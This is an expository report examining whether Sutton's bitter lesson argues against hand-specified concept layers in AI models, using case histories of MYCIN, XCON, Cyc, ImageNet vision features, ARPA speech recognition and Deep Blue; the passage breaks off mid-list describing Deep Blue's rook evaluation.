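# The Bitter Lesson as an Argument Against Hand-Specified Concept Layers

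## Sutton's bitter lesson and what a concept layer is

The bitter lesson is the claim that, over the history of artificial intelligence, general methods that use growing computation overtake methods built on human knowledge of the domain. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, published it as a short essay in 2019, and engineers have since treated it as advice on what to build. One design it seems to count against is the concept layer, a stage inside a model whose units stand for concepts people can name, and through which the model computes its output. Researchers add concept layers so that people can see what an answer is based on and correct it when it is based on a mistake. If the lesson applies to concept layers, more capable models will overtake the systems these researchers are building.

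### Sutton's two claims

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) makes four observations about seventy years of AI research. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and pleases the researcher. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposing approach of scaling up computation through search (trying many possible continuations, as a chess program does with moves) and learning (adjusting a system from data or experience). His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

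Sutton's explanation is that the price of a unit of computation has kept falling exponentially. He writes that most researchers work as if the computation available to them were fixed, in which case human knowledge is one of the few ways left to improve a system. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available. Suppose hand-written rules give a program a head start worth a tenfold increase in computation, and the price of computation halves every two years. A rival without the rules then makes up the difference in under seven years on the same budget.

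That arithmetic alone is not a reason to leave the rules out, since a program could have both the rules and the bigger computer. Sutton grants that the two need not conflict, but he gives three reasons why they do in practice. Researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other. They become attached to the approach they have invested in. And human knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it worse at using computation. The first two reasons concern the habits of researchers. Only the third is about the systems themselves, so an argument against a particular design has to rely mostly on it.

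Sutton has kept to this position. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle, though they have in practice. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), that the lesson is an empirical observation about one period of history and need not hold for the next seventy years. Nobody has derived it from a deeper principle. Readers have also stretched it. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a soft reading, the only one relevant here, that computation has historically beaten human knowledge, from a hard reading that scale is all anyone needs.

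Towards the end of the essay, Sutton also claims that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. He argues that they should build in only the methods that can find and capture this complexity.

This second claim does not depend on the price of computation. A hand-made inventory of the world's objects would be just as incomplete if computers stopped getting cheaper. Falling prices could also make a system with a complete inventory obsolete, if its structure made poor use of larger machines. The second claim is probably the more direct threat to concept layers, since a list of named concepts looks like a simple way to think about the contents of a mind. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* raises a similar objection to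 interpretability research, the field that tries to explain what happens inside trained models. It argues that explaining a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to grasp may be intractable.

### Learned representations

A computer receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, and you can't learn much about the bird in the picture from any single number. Something has to turn the pixels into a more useful description before a program can name the species. For a long time people wrote that step themselves, a practice called feature engineering. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) judged it important but labour-intensive. They saw it as a way to use human ingenuity to make up for the inability of the learning algorithms of the day to extract the relevant information from the data unaided.

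A neural network can form its own description of an input. Each of its layers computes a list of numbers from the list before it, and training adjusts the computation at every layer to improve the final answer. The intermediate lists are the network's internal descriptions of the input, called learned representations. Nobody decides in advance what any number in them stands for. *Deep Learning for AI*, the Turing Lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, contrasts this with an older paradigm in which people designed both the symbols and the rules of inference that operate on them. In the newer paradigm, people design (or evolve) the rules for changing the network's connections, and the network learns its representations from data.

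Every network still has priors, which are assumptions about the world that designers build in to help it learn. The 2012 review lists several generic ones, including smoothness, the assumption that similar inputs usually have similar answers. Another is that abstract concepts build on less abstract ones, which is a reason for stacking many layers. Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, the use of the same small filter at every position in an image. None of these assumptions is specific to birds, knees or traffic. The bitter lesson is an argument against building in knowledge of a particular domain, which is not always easy to distinguish from a generic prior.

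### Concept layers

A concept layer puts named content back into the middle of a network. The standard example is the concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts from the input and then predicts the answer from those concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the design its present form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One part of the model, *g*, maps the input *x* to a score for each of the concepts *c*. A second part, *f*, predicts the answer *y* from those scores alone, so the whole prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)).

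Given a photograph of a goldfinch, the first part might give a score of 0.95 to "black wings", 0.02 to "grey wings" and 0.90 to "cone-shaped beak". The second part uses those three scores to predict "goldfinch" rather than "crow", because crows also have black wings but have a different beak. If the model has misjudged the beak, a person can change that score by hand, and the predicted species changes with it. The bird's yellow breast has no unit of its own, so it should not affect the answer unless someone adds one.

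The real version is larger. Koh and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes for things like wing colour and beak shape. To build the model they took an ordinary network, resized one of its layers so that it had one unit per concept, and added a term to the training objective. In the version that trains both parts together, training minimises

(error on the answer) + λ × (error on the concepts),

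where the number λ sets how strongly training pulls each unit towards the concept it is named after. With λ at zero the pull disappears and what remains is an unconstrained model, the same kind of model trained without a concept layer. The price of the method is that somebody must label the training examples with concepts as well as answers. Once training is over, the model needs only the photograph.

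A layer of 112 yes-or-no units can take 2<sup>112</sup> patterns, about 5 × 10<sup>33</sup>, which is far more than 200 species require. The layer can still be inadequate if the answer depends on distinctions that people didn't think to name. How much such omissions matter depends on whether the layer is closed or open. In a closed layer, everything the output depends on must pass through the named concepts, while an open layer has an added channel for whatever they miss.

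### What people specify, and what they leave to training

"Hand-specified" means chosen by people before training rather than learned by the model during training. People can specify three parts of a system like this: the list of concepts, how the system detects each one, and how the concepts combine into an answer. A programmer who writes "wings are black if the average pixel in this region is darker than 40" has specified a detector. One who writes "black wings and a cone-shaped beak mean goldfinch" has specified a combination. Koh and colleagues specify neither the detectors nor the combination. They find that their method and feature engineering both require people to specify the intermediate concepts, but that a concept bottleneck model learns the mapping from raw input to concept, while feature engineering relies on handwritten functions.

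Even the list of concepts does not have to come from a person. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, as summarised in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026), takes its concepts from descriptions that GPT-3 writes for each class, then trains the layer to match image features to those descriptions. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) instead extracts the concepts from an already trained network. People then name each concept by looking at the images that activate it most strongly, but according to the paper, this manual labelling does not scale to large numbers of concepts.

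| Kind of system | List of concepts | Detection of each concept | Combination into an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program written wholly by hand | People | People | People |
| Handwritten features with a trained classifier | People | People | Training |
| Concept bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues | People | Training, from labelled examples | Training |
| Label-free concept bottleneck model | A language model | Training, without concept labels from people | Training |
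| Concepts extracted from a trained network | The network; people name them afterwards | Training | Training |
| Unconstrained model | None | None | Training |

The phrase "built on human knowledge" describes the top row completely and the bottom row hardly at all. Most concept layers fall in between, where people decide the list of concepts and little else.

### The argument in four premises

Sutton's essay does not mention concept layers. Using it to argue against them requires four premises, and the last two go beyond anything he wrote.

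1. General methods overtook the systems that people had built on hand-specified content.
2. They did so because fixed content cannot use extra data and computation.
3. A concept layer in a capable model is content of the same kind.
4. Its cost will therefore grow with the model, and developers abandon the costlier system.

Premise 1 is a matter of historical record, and the evidence for it consists of case histories. For each case, the relevant questions are which of the three things people had specified, what replaced the system, and how much better the replacement performed. In a case close to the subject of this report, Koh and colleagues report that neural networks without a concept stage overtook early concept bottleneck models in accuracy, in both face recognition and animal identification. In a recent case, Mollick (2026) recalls in *The Dot and the Swarm* that people built elaborate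 chains of prompts to guide language models through a task one step at a time, until newer models were better at planning the steps themselves.

Premise 2 makes a causal claim, which a sequence of events alone cannot establish. A hand-built system may lose because its content is fixed, its builders ran out of money, or its rival had better data. Theory can help by working out what information a fixed set of concepts can pass on. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, points to the likely mechanism, which is that squeezing a rich input through a small number of expert-defined concepts may lose information that those concepts do not capture. In its strict form, the premise predicts a loss floor, a level of error that a system cannot get below however much computation it receives. Researchers can test for this floor by training the same network with and without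 the concept layer and changing nothing else.

Premise 3 extends the argument from old systems to new ones, and the evidence for it is partly conceptual. Some engineers find the step obvious. In *where the bitter lesson ends* (2024), George Hotz, who founded the driving-software company comma, reasons that human DNA contains no reference to traffic cones and people learn about them from data, so a driving program's code should not refer to them either. He also asks why hard-coding what *is* in the DNA should be acceptable, so the principle has no obvious limit. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability research, says the bitter lesson forbids hard-wiring human preconceptions. It presents the company's own method, which steers what a model learns during training, as consistent with the lesson.

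The step could fail for two reasons. First, a hand-written list with learned detectors may behave differently from a system in which people wrote everything. Second, the researchers Sutton describes added knowledge to improve their systems' performance, whereas designers often impose a concept layer as a legibility constraint, a restriction on a model's form or contents meant to let people read it. Experiments can partly settle whether this difference in purpose affects any loss in performance.

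Premise 4 makes one prediction about machines and another about the people who pay for them. "Cost" here mainly means the accuracy a model gives up compared with an unconstrained model trained with the same data and computation, though it also includes the labour of labelling concepts. Studies commonly find some cost. For example, *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) reports that even the newer designs, which generate their concept labels automatically, predict less well than standard image models. But a gap measured at one model size does not show whether it widens as models grow. The natural test is a scaling experiment that trains matched pairs of constrained and unconstrained models at several sizes and compares their curves.

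As models grow, their concepts could become more or less like human ones. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that people and machines do not necessarily share the same concepts, which would make any human list a poor fit. The paper also describes the opposite hypothesis, that all large enough neural systems arrive at the same concepts, perhaps only if they share an environment or a task. If that is true, the mismatch should shrink as models grow, and the disadvantage of using a well-chosen list might shrink with it.

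Testing the prediction about people requires evidence from systems in use. Developers make trade-offs to get things they want, and a hospital or a regulator may be willing to give up some accuracy for a legible model. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* presents the pessimistic view that the fastest path to more powerful systems will probably continue to shed little light on how they work. On that view, a concept layer could disappear even if it worked, because it improved more slowly than the alternative in a market where developers compete on capability.

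## Case history: expert systems

An expert system is a program that solves problems in a narrow field by applying rules obtained from specialists. Expert systems spread from university laboratories into companies during the 1980s, and they are the clearest case of AI built on human knowledge. MYCIN, one of the best documented, gave advice that outside specialists rated at least as highly as that of experienced doctors, and no learned system was ready to replace it when its builders retired it. This history complicates the claim, often made in online arguments against legible AI, that expert systems prove it has already failed.

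### How MYCIN worked

Researchers at Stanford began work in 1972 on MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating serious blood infections and, later, meningitis. Doctors often have to choose antibiotics for these illnesses before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to work from incomplete evidence.

The last version of MYCIN had about 500 rules. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives one of them in English: if an organism is gram-negative (it does not hold a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*, a group of bacteria that includes one cause of meningitis.

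MYCIN applied its rules backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it gathered every rule with a conclusion about the organism's identity and checked the conditions of each. An unknown condition became a new goal with rules of its own. If no rule could settle a condition, the program prompted the doctor for the answer.

The 0.8 in the *Neisseria* rule is a certainty factor, a number that an expert attaches to a rule to show how strongly its conditions support its conclusion. If two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors *X* and *Y*, the combined factor is *X* + *Y*(1 − *X*). Suppose the factors are 0.6 and 0.4. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 between the conclusion and certainty, and the second closes four tenths of that gap:

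0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76.

The order makes no difference, since 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) is also 0.76. The total can never exceed 1, though many pieces of weak evidence can bring it close. MYCIN treated any value at or below 0.2 as unknown.

Evidence against a conclusion was harder to handle. The first version totalled the evidence for and against separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine favourable rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, just under the threshold. The builders later divided the difference by one minus the smaller of the two totals, which in this case gives 0.199 / 0.2, or 0.995.

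MYCIN's certainty factors look more exact than they needed to be. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in the 1984 book by MYCIN's builders about the project, describes an experiment in which William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every factor to a coarser scale. When they rounded to the nearest 0.2, the recommended treatment stayed the same in all ten. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in only three, partly because a single drug often covers several organisms. The experiment suggests that MYCIN's performance came mainly from what its rules linked together, and much less from their weights.

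A doctor could question MYCIN during a consultation. In an example from Scott and colleagues, the program prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If the doctor types WHY, the program prints the rule it is evaluating and lists the conditions already established separately from the one in question. Here the rule uses the answer to decide whether the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY shows the next level of reasoning, where the family helps to identify the organism. Typing HOW with the number of a condition shows the rules that established it, or a note that the doctor supplied the fact.

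These answers were accurate explanations of MYCIN's advice, which are hard to get from a neural network, because the rules on the screen were the ones that produced the advice. People had specified both the concepts and how they combined. But MYCIN had no detectors for most of its concepts. A doctor did the job of the first half of a concept bottleneck model by looking at the patient, deciding whether the rash counted as purpura, and typing in the answer.

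### The blinded evaluation

MYCIN's builders tested its advice three times. The last and most careful test appeared in a medical journal as *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), and in their book as *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital. For each case the researchers collected ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had received, and one each from five Stanford specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. MYCIN and all the prescribers except the treating doctors worked from the same written summary.

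Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions, which came in random order and a standard format. They did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist would have given it or considered it a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (out of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
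|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's lead over the best of the Stanford specialists means little, because it received 52 acceptable ratings to the specialist's 50 over only ten cases. Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the study's main limitation. The evaluators also disagreed so much that nobody could have scored close to 100%, so MYCIN's 65% does not mean that it was wrong a third of the time. For one patient, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone. Four evaluators would have done the same, and the other four rejected it because they would have added a second drug.

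The study supports the claim that a few hundred handwritten rules could match specialists on a narrow but difficult task. This is the short-term gain that Sutton describes. It is harder to explain why the early success did not lead to anything larger.

### XCON and its upkeep

The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation depended on XCON for years. The company sold its VAX machines as collections of parts, so somebody had to check that each order was complete and that everything would fit together. Digital had failed to write a conventional program to do this. *The Formative Years* describes how McDermott built XCON, a rule-based program first called R1, for Digital at Carnegie Mellon University. The program added or replaced components in a customer's order where necessary and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so parts of a typical system should go together. Digital's manufacturing organisation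 began using it regularly in January 1980.

R1/XCon was a commercial success by most accounts. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98% accuracy and saved Digital an estimated $25 million a year. According to course notes from the University of Auckland, Digital itself claimed savings of about $40 million. Both savings figures are second-hand, and neither source shows how they were calculated.

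XCON had about 750 rules when Digital received it in 1980. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, Soloway and colleagues (1987) reported that it had 6,200 rules after seven years and that roughly half of them changed every year. They considered the system's performance satisfactory, but it was becoming harder to change. Digital responded by designing a new rule language, RIME, and rewriting the system in it.

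Digital kept changing its products, so any configuration program would have required some of this work. A learned system would have needed new examples of correct orders for each new disk drive, whereas an engineer can write a rule before any customer has ordered the drive. The growing difficulty of each change is better evidence against handwritten rules, because it suggests that the rules depended on one another in ways the people who wrote them could no longer follow.

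### Getting knowledge out of experts

MYCIN's builders had already run into this dependence. They had hoped that an expert could add a rule without looking at the others, but *Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of their book, concedes that this was too optimistic. Rules interact through their certainty factors. Two rules that each support streptococcus with a factor of 0.1 combine to 0.19, which is below the threshold, so MYCIN discards the hypothesis. Adding a third rule of the same strength raises the total to 0.271, and MYCIN keeps the hypothesis, so the new rule changes the effect of the first two. In 1976 Jan Aikins, a member of the project, emailed her colleagues to ask whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without damaging the set that Victor Yu had written at Stanford, which she doubted.

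Writing the rules was also slow. A specialist had to explain the field to a knowledge engineer, a programmer who knew much less about it. The engineer turned the specialist's statements into rules and reran old cases to see whether anything had broken. The specialist then tried new cases until the program made a mistake, and they repeated the process. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the book, calls knowledge acquisition "the critical bottleneck in building expert systems". The builders never found a good way to merge the knowledge of experts who thought in different concepts, and their best suggestion was to put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent. Bennett and Engelmore, in *Experience Using EMYCIN*, met the same bottleneck when they reused MYCIN's machinery outside medicine, including in a program that advised engineers on structural analysis.

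Concept bottleneck models avoid most of this labour, since nobody has to write 500 rules or guess their weights. Specialists may still disagree about the concepts and labels, though label-free models reduce the work of specifying them. The knowledge-acquisition problem, a strong argument against expert systems, is therefore a weaker one against concept layers, and it could weaken further as language models improve.

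### Brittleness, and Cyc's attempt to cure it

Expert systems also failed abruptly in cases their builders had not foreseen. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, attribute this to how builders wrote down knowledge. The rules covered a single task and often did not state the conditions under which they held. MYCIN, for example, had no general knowledge. John McCarthy once told it that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, and the program accepted this.

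In a more serious example, Clancey (1982) recalls in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that a fungal form of meningitis once appeared unexpectedly in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally caught it by visiting the San Joaquin Valley, but that year unusual winds had carried the organism to the coast. A doctor who knows how the disease spreads can work this out, but MYCIN could not diagnose such a case because its rules linked facts about patients to diseases without describing how an organism travels.

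The most ambitious response to brittleness was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. He believed that expert systems failed because they lacked common sense, and that people would have to supply it by hand. His team wrote everyday facts in a formal logical language, for instance that a person can't be in two places at once or that people who have died stay dead. Lenat expected that once the system had enough of these facts, it would be able to learn most of the rest by reading.

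Cyc became very large, and Cycorp, the company formed to develop it, sold it for specialised uses such as answering complicated questions about medical records. It did not become the self-educating system that Lenat had planned. Cycorp published little that would let outsiders compare Cyc with other systems, so it is hard to say exactly how much the decades of work achieved. Training on text eventually gave language models the broad everyday knowledge that Lenat wanted. Of the three systems in this section, Cyc fits the bitter lesson best, because its developers had decades to work, its goal was general, and a method that relied on learning and computation reached much of that goal first.

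MYCIN's builders meant to try it on hospital wards but never did, and according to *Major Lessons from This Work* they retired its infectious disease rules in 1978, before the blinded evaluation was published. A consultation took 50 or 60 typed answers. Doctors could not enter an important fact until the program asked for it, and they had to type in laboratory results that were already stored on other computers in the same building. They preferred to telephone a specialist. These were problems with using the program rather than with its medical rules, and more computation for a rival method played no part in them.

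### Readable rules without reasons

MYCIN also matters to the argument about concept layers because its builders checked whether people could learn from its rules. In the late 1970s Clancey built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students using MYCIN's rules and explanations. He expected a routine job and was surprised by "how little the facility could accomplish for a student". He explained what was missing in a 1983 journal article.

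His main example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Anyone can read the rule, but it doesn't include the reason, which is that the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth. A doctor who knows the reason would still prescribe tetracycline if it were the only drug that could save a child's life, but a reader couldn't learn of this exception from the rule alone.

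Other omissions were harder to see. One rule links alcoholism to certain kinds of meningitis, but first checks that the patient is over 17. The age check has no medical role. The rule's author had assumed that children are not alcoholics and wanted to spare the doctor a silly question. Elsewhere, the order of the conditions contained a diagnostic strategy, such as establishing that the patient has an infection, then that it is meningitis, and only then that bacteria are the cause. MYCIN followed this strategy, but the strategy was never stated in a form that WHY could display. The order in which MYCIN tried competing rules, by contrast, was often just their numerical order, so a student who looked for medical reasoning in the sequence of questions would sometimes have mistaken an arbitrary order for a medical one.

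Even the names could mislead. Clancey describes how the concept of "significance" came to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a sample, because authors kept using it for whatever they needed. The advice stayed correct, so testing it would not have exposed the problem. The certainty factors had a similar defect. MYCIN gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burned patients partly because the organism is dangerous and resists common drugs, so a reader who took that weight for a probability would have misunderstood it. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, a later review, recommends replacing these factors with belief networks, which correct the arithmetic but still use named concepts, connected by probabilities.

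One defence of MYCIN is that its rules may have accurately recorded what the experts used. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. Experts seem to store many such rules without the steps behind them. Clancey also points out that an explanation has no natural stopping place. The tetracycline rule, for example, leads quickly into the theory of chemical bonds. How much explanation a person needs depends on what they already know. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) went further and described transparency as a relation between a design and its users' practices, no longer as a property of the design alone.

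Readable units in a concept layer are therefore only part of an explanation. The bird model can show that its answer depends on a cone-shaped beak, but not why beak shape separates finches from crows. A beginner may need to know why. An ornithologist probably doesn't, and can still use the display to notice that the model has misread the beak. Clancey's finding is strong evidence against the claim that a model with named concepts explains itself, but much weaker evidence against using those names to find and correct mistakes.

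To build NEOMYCIN, a version of MYCIN that stated its strategy separately from its medical facts, Clancey needed many hours with the people who wrote MYCIN's rules to untangle what the rules were for. Each rule was short and in plain English, but people who had not written the rules still found them difficult to modify. A system can be hard to understand as a whole even when each rule is readable, and this probably also happened to XCON at 6,200 rules.

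### Diagnosis today, and the rules that remain

Learned systems now solve much harder diagnostic problems than MYCIN could attempt. In 2025 Microsoft researchers used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to test a system built on language models. It had to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order before naming a disease. With OpenAI's o3 model it reached the correct diagnosis in at least 80% of the cases. A group of practising physicians averaged about 20%, although the researchers did not let them look anything up, which doctors with a puzzling patient would normally do.

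These scores can't be compared with MYCIN's 65%, which measured how often judges approved of a treatment, but the systems differ greatly in scope. MYCIN chose from a fixed list of 120 organisms, and a person had to describe the patient in its vocabulary. A language model can take the case as a doctor wrote it and consider any disease in the medical literature. It can also write out reasons for its answer, but unlike MYCIN's printed rules, those reasons are not guaranteed to have produced the answer.

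Handwritten rules are still used in tax and payroll programs, network firewalls, and software that checks whether the parts of a complex product fit together. In many of these uses, the rule is something people decided, rather than an approximation of a richer pattern in the world. A legislature sets a tax threshold, for example, so a model that learned it from past returns could at best recover what a programmer can copy from the statute, and would be out of date on the day the law changed. The people who wrote the law also decided which categories exist, so the rules' vocabulary is complete.

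Hospitals also use handwritten rules for safety checks that don't require a diagnosis. Prescribing software commonly warns a doctor when a drug conflicts with a patient's age, allergies or other medicines, much as MYCIN's tetracycline rule did. The warning has to appear every time its conditions hold, and a pharmacist has to be able to check the rule against a reference book and correct it without changing the rest of the system.

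## Case history: hand-designed features in vision, speech and chess

Learned systems replaced hand-built ones in image recognition, speech recognition and chess, whereas MYCIN's builders retired it without a better program to replace it. In two of the three fields, both kinds of system were first compared on a common test, so the results show how far the hand-built systems had fallen behind. Sutton uses all three fields as examples. His account of vision is largely accurate, but the systems that won the famous speech and chess contests contained much more human knowledge than his essay suggests.

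### Vision: edge histograms and ImageNet

In the 2000s, programs that recognised objects in photographs usually began by computing features that a researcher had designed. One of the best known is the histogram of oriented gradients, which Dalal and Triggs used in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005) to find people in photographs. It records the direction and strength of the edges in each part of a patch of 64 by 128 pixels, roughly the shape of a standing person.

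1. At each pixel, the program subtracts the brightness on the left from the brightness on the right, and the brightness above from the brightness below. If the differences are 40 and 30, the gradient has a strength of √(40² + 30²) = 50 and a direction of about 37 degrees. In a colour picture the program uses whichever colour channel has the strongest gradient.
2. The program divides the patch into cells of 8 by 8 pixels. Each cell has nine bins, one for every 20 degrees of direction, and each pixel adds its gradient strength to the nearest bins. The example pixel lies between the bins centred on 30 and 50 degrees, so it adds about 33 to one and 17 to the other.
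3. Four neighbouring cells make a block with 4 × 9 = 36 numbers. The program rescales these numbers together, so that a dim photograph gives much the same result as a bright one.
4. The blocks overlap by half, which leaves room for 7 across and 15 down, or 105 in all. Joined end to end, they describe the patch in 105 × 36 = 3,780 numbers.

A classifier then learns from example pictures how much weight to give each of the 3,780 numbers. SIFT, an earlier design by David Lowe, applies the same idea to small regions around distinctive points in an image, describing each region with 128 numbers. In both cases people specified how to describe the image, and the system learned how to interpret that description.

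The big test of these features was the ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and it made an error if none of them was right. The best hand-designed entry in the results published by ImageNet (2012) came from a team at the University of Tokyo. It combined SIFT, a colour version of SIFT, and two other designs that describe texture and overall layout, and it had an error rate of 26.2%. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network that worked directly from the pixels and had an error rate of 16.4%.

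That is more than a third fewer errors, and according to ImageNet's own analysis, the network beat the Tokyo entry in nearly all the categories. In a second task, where programs also had to mark the object's position, the network's error rate was 34.2%, compared with 50.0% for the best hand-designed entry.

Better data can't explain the result, because the 16.4% came from a network trained only on the images that the organisers gave every entrant. Adding more images lowered the error rate only to 15.3%. Computation is a more likely explanation, since the network had 60 million adjustable parameters and took about a week to train on two graphics processors. But the entries also differed in their classifiers and in how they used the training images, so the contest doesn't show how much of the ten-point gap came from the hand-designed features.

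The same results also count against a strict reading of premise 2, that fixed content cannot use extra computation. A team from Xerox and the French institute INRIA entered two systems built on the same SIFT and colour measurements. One summarised each image in about 64,000 numbers and had an error rate of 33.4%, while the other used about a million numbers and had an error rate of 27.1%. Hand-designed features were still improving with size in 2012, though several teams using them had ended up with similar error rates, around 26 to 27%.

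The Toronto network also had some human design, since its first five layers used convolution, but convolution is a generic prior that contains no knowledge of particular objects.

### Speech: the competition that Harpy won

In 1971 the Pentagon's research agency ARPA, later renamed DARPA, began a five-year programme to build machines that could understand connected speech. The target was to handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. In Sutton's account, the entrants relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and newer statistical methods based on hidden Markov models beat them. The statistical methods did not win this competition, though they did prevail later.

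In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy describes the sequence of systems his group at Carnegie Mellon University built for the programme. Hearsay-I, demonstrated in 1972, had separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning, which passed hypotheses to each other through a shared store of data. When people played chess with it by voice, it used the position on the board to rule out sentences that made no sense. Over a range of tasks, it got 69% of sentences wrong.

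Dragon, from 1974, was the statistical system. James Baker treated speech as a hidden Markov model, a chain of states that a listener cannot observe directly. Each state has a probability of leading to each other state and of producing each kind of sound. Dragon searched every path through the states to be certain of finding the one that best matched a recording. It got 51% of sentences wrong, clearly fewer than Hearsay-I, but it was five to ten times slower. This comparison fits the bitter lesson well, since a more general method did better by using more computation.

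Harpy met the target in 1976. Bruce Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), explains that he built it after analysing which design choices had mattered in Hearsay-I and Dragon. Harpy kept Dragon's network of states but dropped the probabilities of moving between them. A separate program compiled one large network in advance from the grammar, the pronunciations of each word, and rules for how sounds change where two words meet. Each path through this network was an acceptable pronunciation of a sentence the grammar allowed.

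Harpy compared a recording with the network from left to right. After each segment of sound, it discarded every path that scored much worse than the best one so far, a method called beam search. If the speaker began with "please", Harpy could keep the paths for both "please help" and "please show" until the next sounds distinguished them. Dragon would also have kept following the paths that Harpy discarded. On the 1,011-word task, Harpy got 3% of words and the meaning of 5% of sentences wrong, and it ran about ten times faster than the programme required.

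Harpy, the winner, combined human knowledge with efficient search. It also used some learning, since Lowerre obtained its sound templates from recordings by semi-automatic methods. The Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* credits beam search for the victory, while Reddy emphasised the knowledge. He called speech one of the few areas of AI where adding knowledge had made a system both faster and more accurate, and he thought compiling that knowledge in advance allowed Harpy to consider so many alternatives.

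Harpy's weakness was that its network had to contain every sentence it could accept. Reddy acknowledged that the method needed a lot of memory and did not extend easily to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words, though he expected better storage to solve this. Researchers elsewhere, notably at IBM, returned to hidden Markov models and estimated their probabilities from recordings. They could then improve a recogniser by collecting more speech instead of writing more rules. Picone, in *Continuous Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models*, describes a progression from heuristic algorithms to detailed statistical approaches and dates the arrival of Markov models to the mid-1970s.

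By the early 1990s, statistical recognisers running on ordinary workstations could handle continuous speech from speakers who were not in their training data, with vocabularies of a few thousand words. Their margin of victory can't be reduced to a single number, because the victory took more than a decade and the tasks changed during that time.

These recognisers still had named parts. People supplied the list of phonemes and a dictionary that spelled out each word in them, while training determined what each phoneme sounded like. A concept bottleneck model has a similar division of labour. Neural networks began to replace the acoustic half of the system around 2010, and later designs went straight from sound to letters or pieces of words. Leading systems eventually dropped phonemes, which is consistent with the bitter lesson, but they had used them for about forty years while computation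 became far cheaper, and for most of that time phonemes helped.

### Chess: Deep Blue's 8,000 features

A chess program can rarely search to the end of the game, so it needs an evaluation function to score how good a position is when the search stops. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997, searched an average of 126 million positions a second during the match (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*).

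It also had an elaborate evaluation function. The chips recognised roughly 8,000 patterns, each with its own value, and the evaluation was essentially the sum of the values of the patterns present. Some patterns were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square. Others were ideas a chess teacher would recognise, such as king safety, trapped pieces and passed pawns (pawns with no enemy pawn left to stop them).

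The table for rooks shows the level of detail. A rook moves in straight lines and is usually strongest on a file, a column of the board, with no pawns in its way. For each file, Deep Blue checked five things:

- whether an enemy pawn stood on it (2 possibilities)
- how well the enemy blocked or guarded it (4)
- whether one of its own pawns stood on it (2)
- how many of its rooks were free of its own pawns (3)
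- how close the file was to the centre (4)

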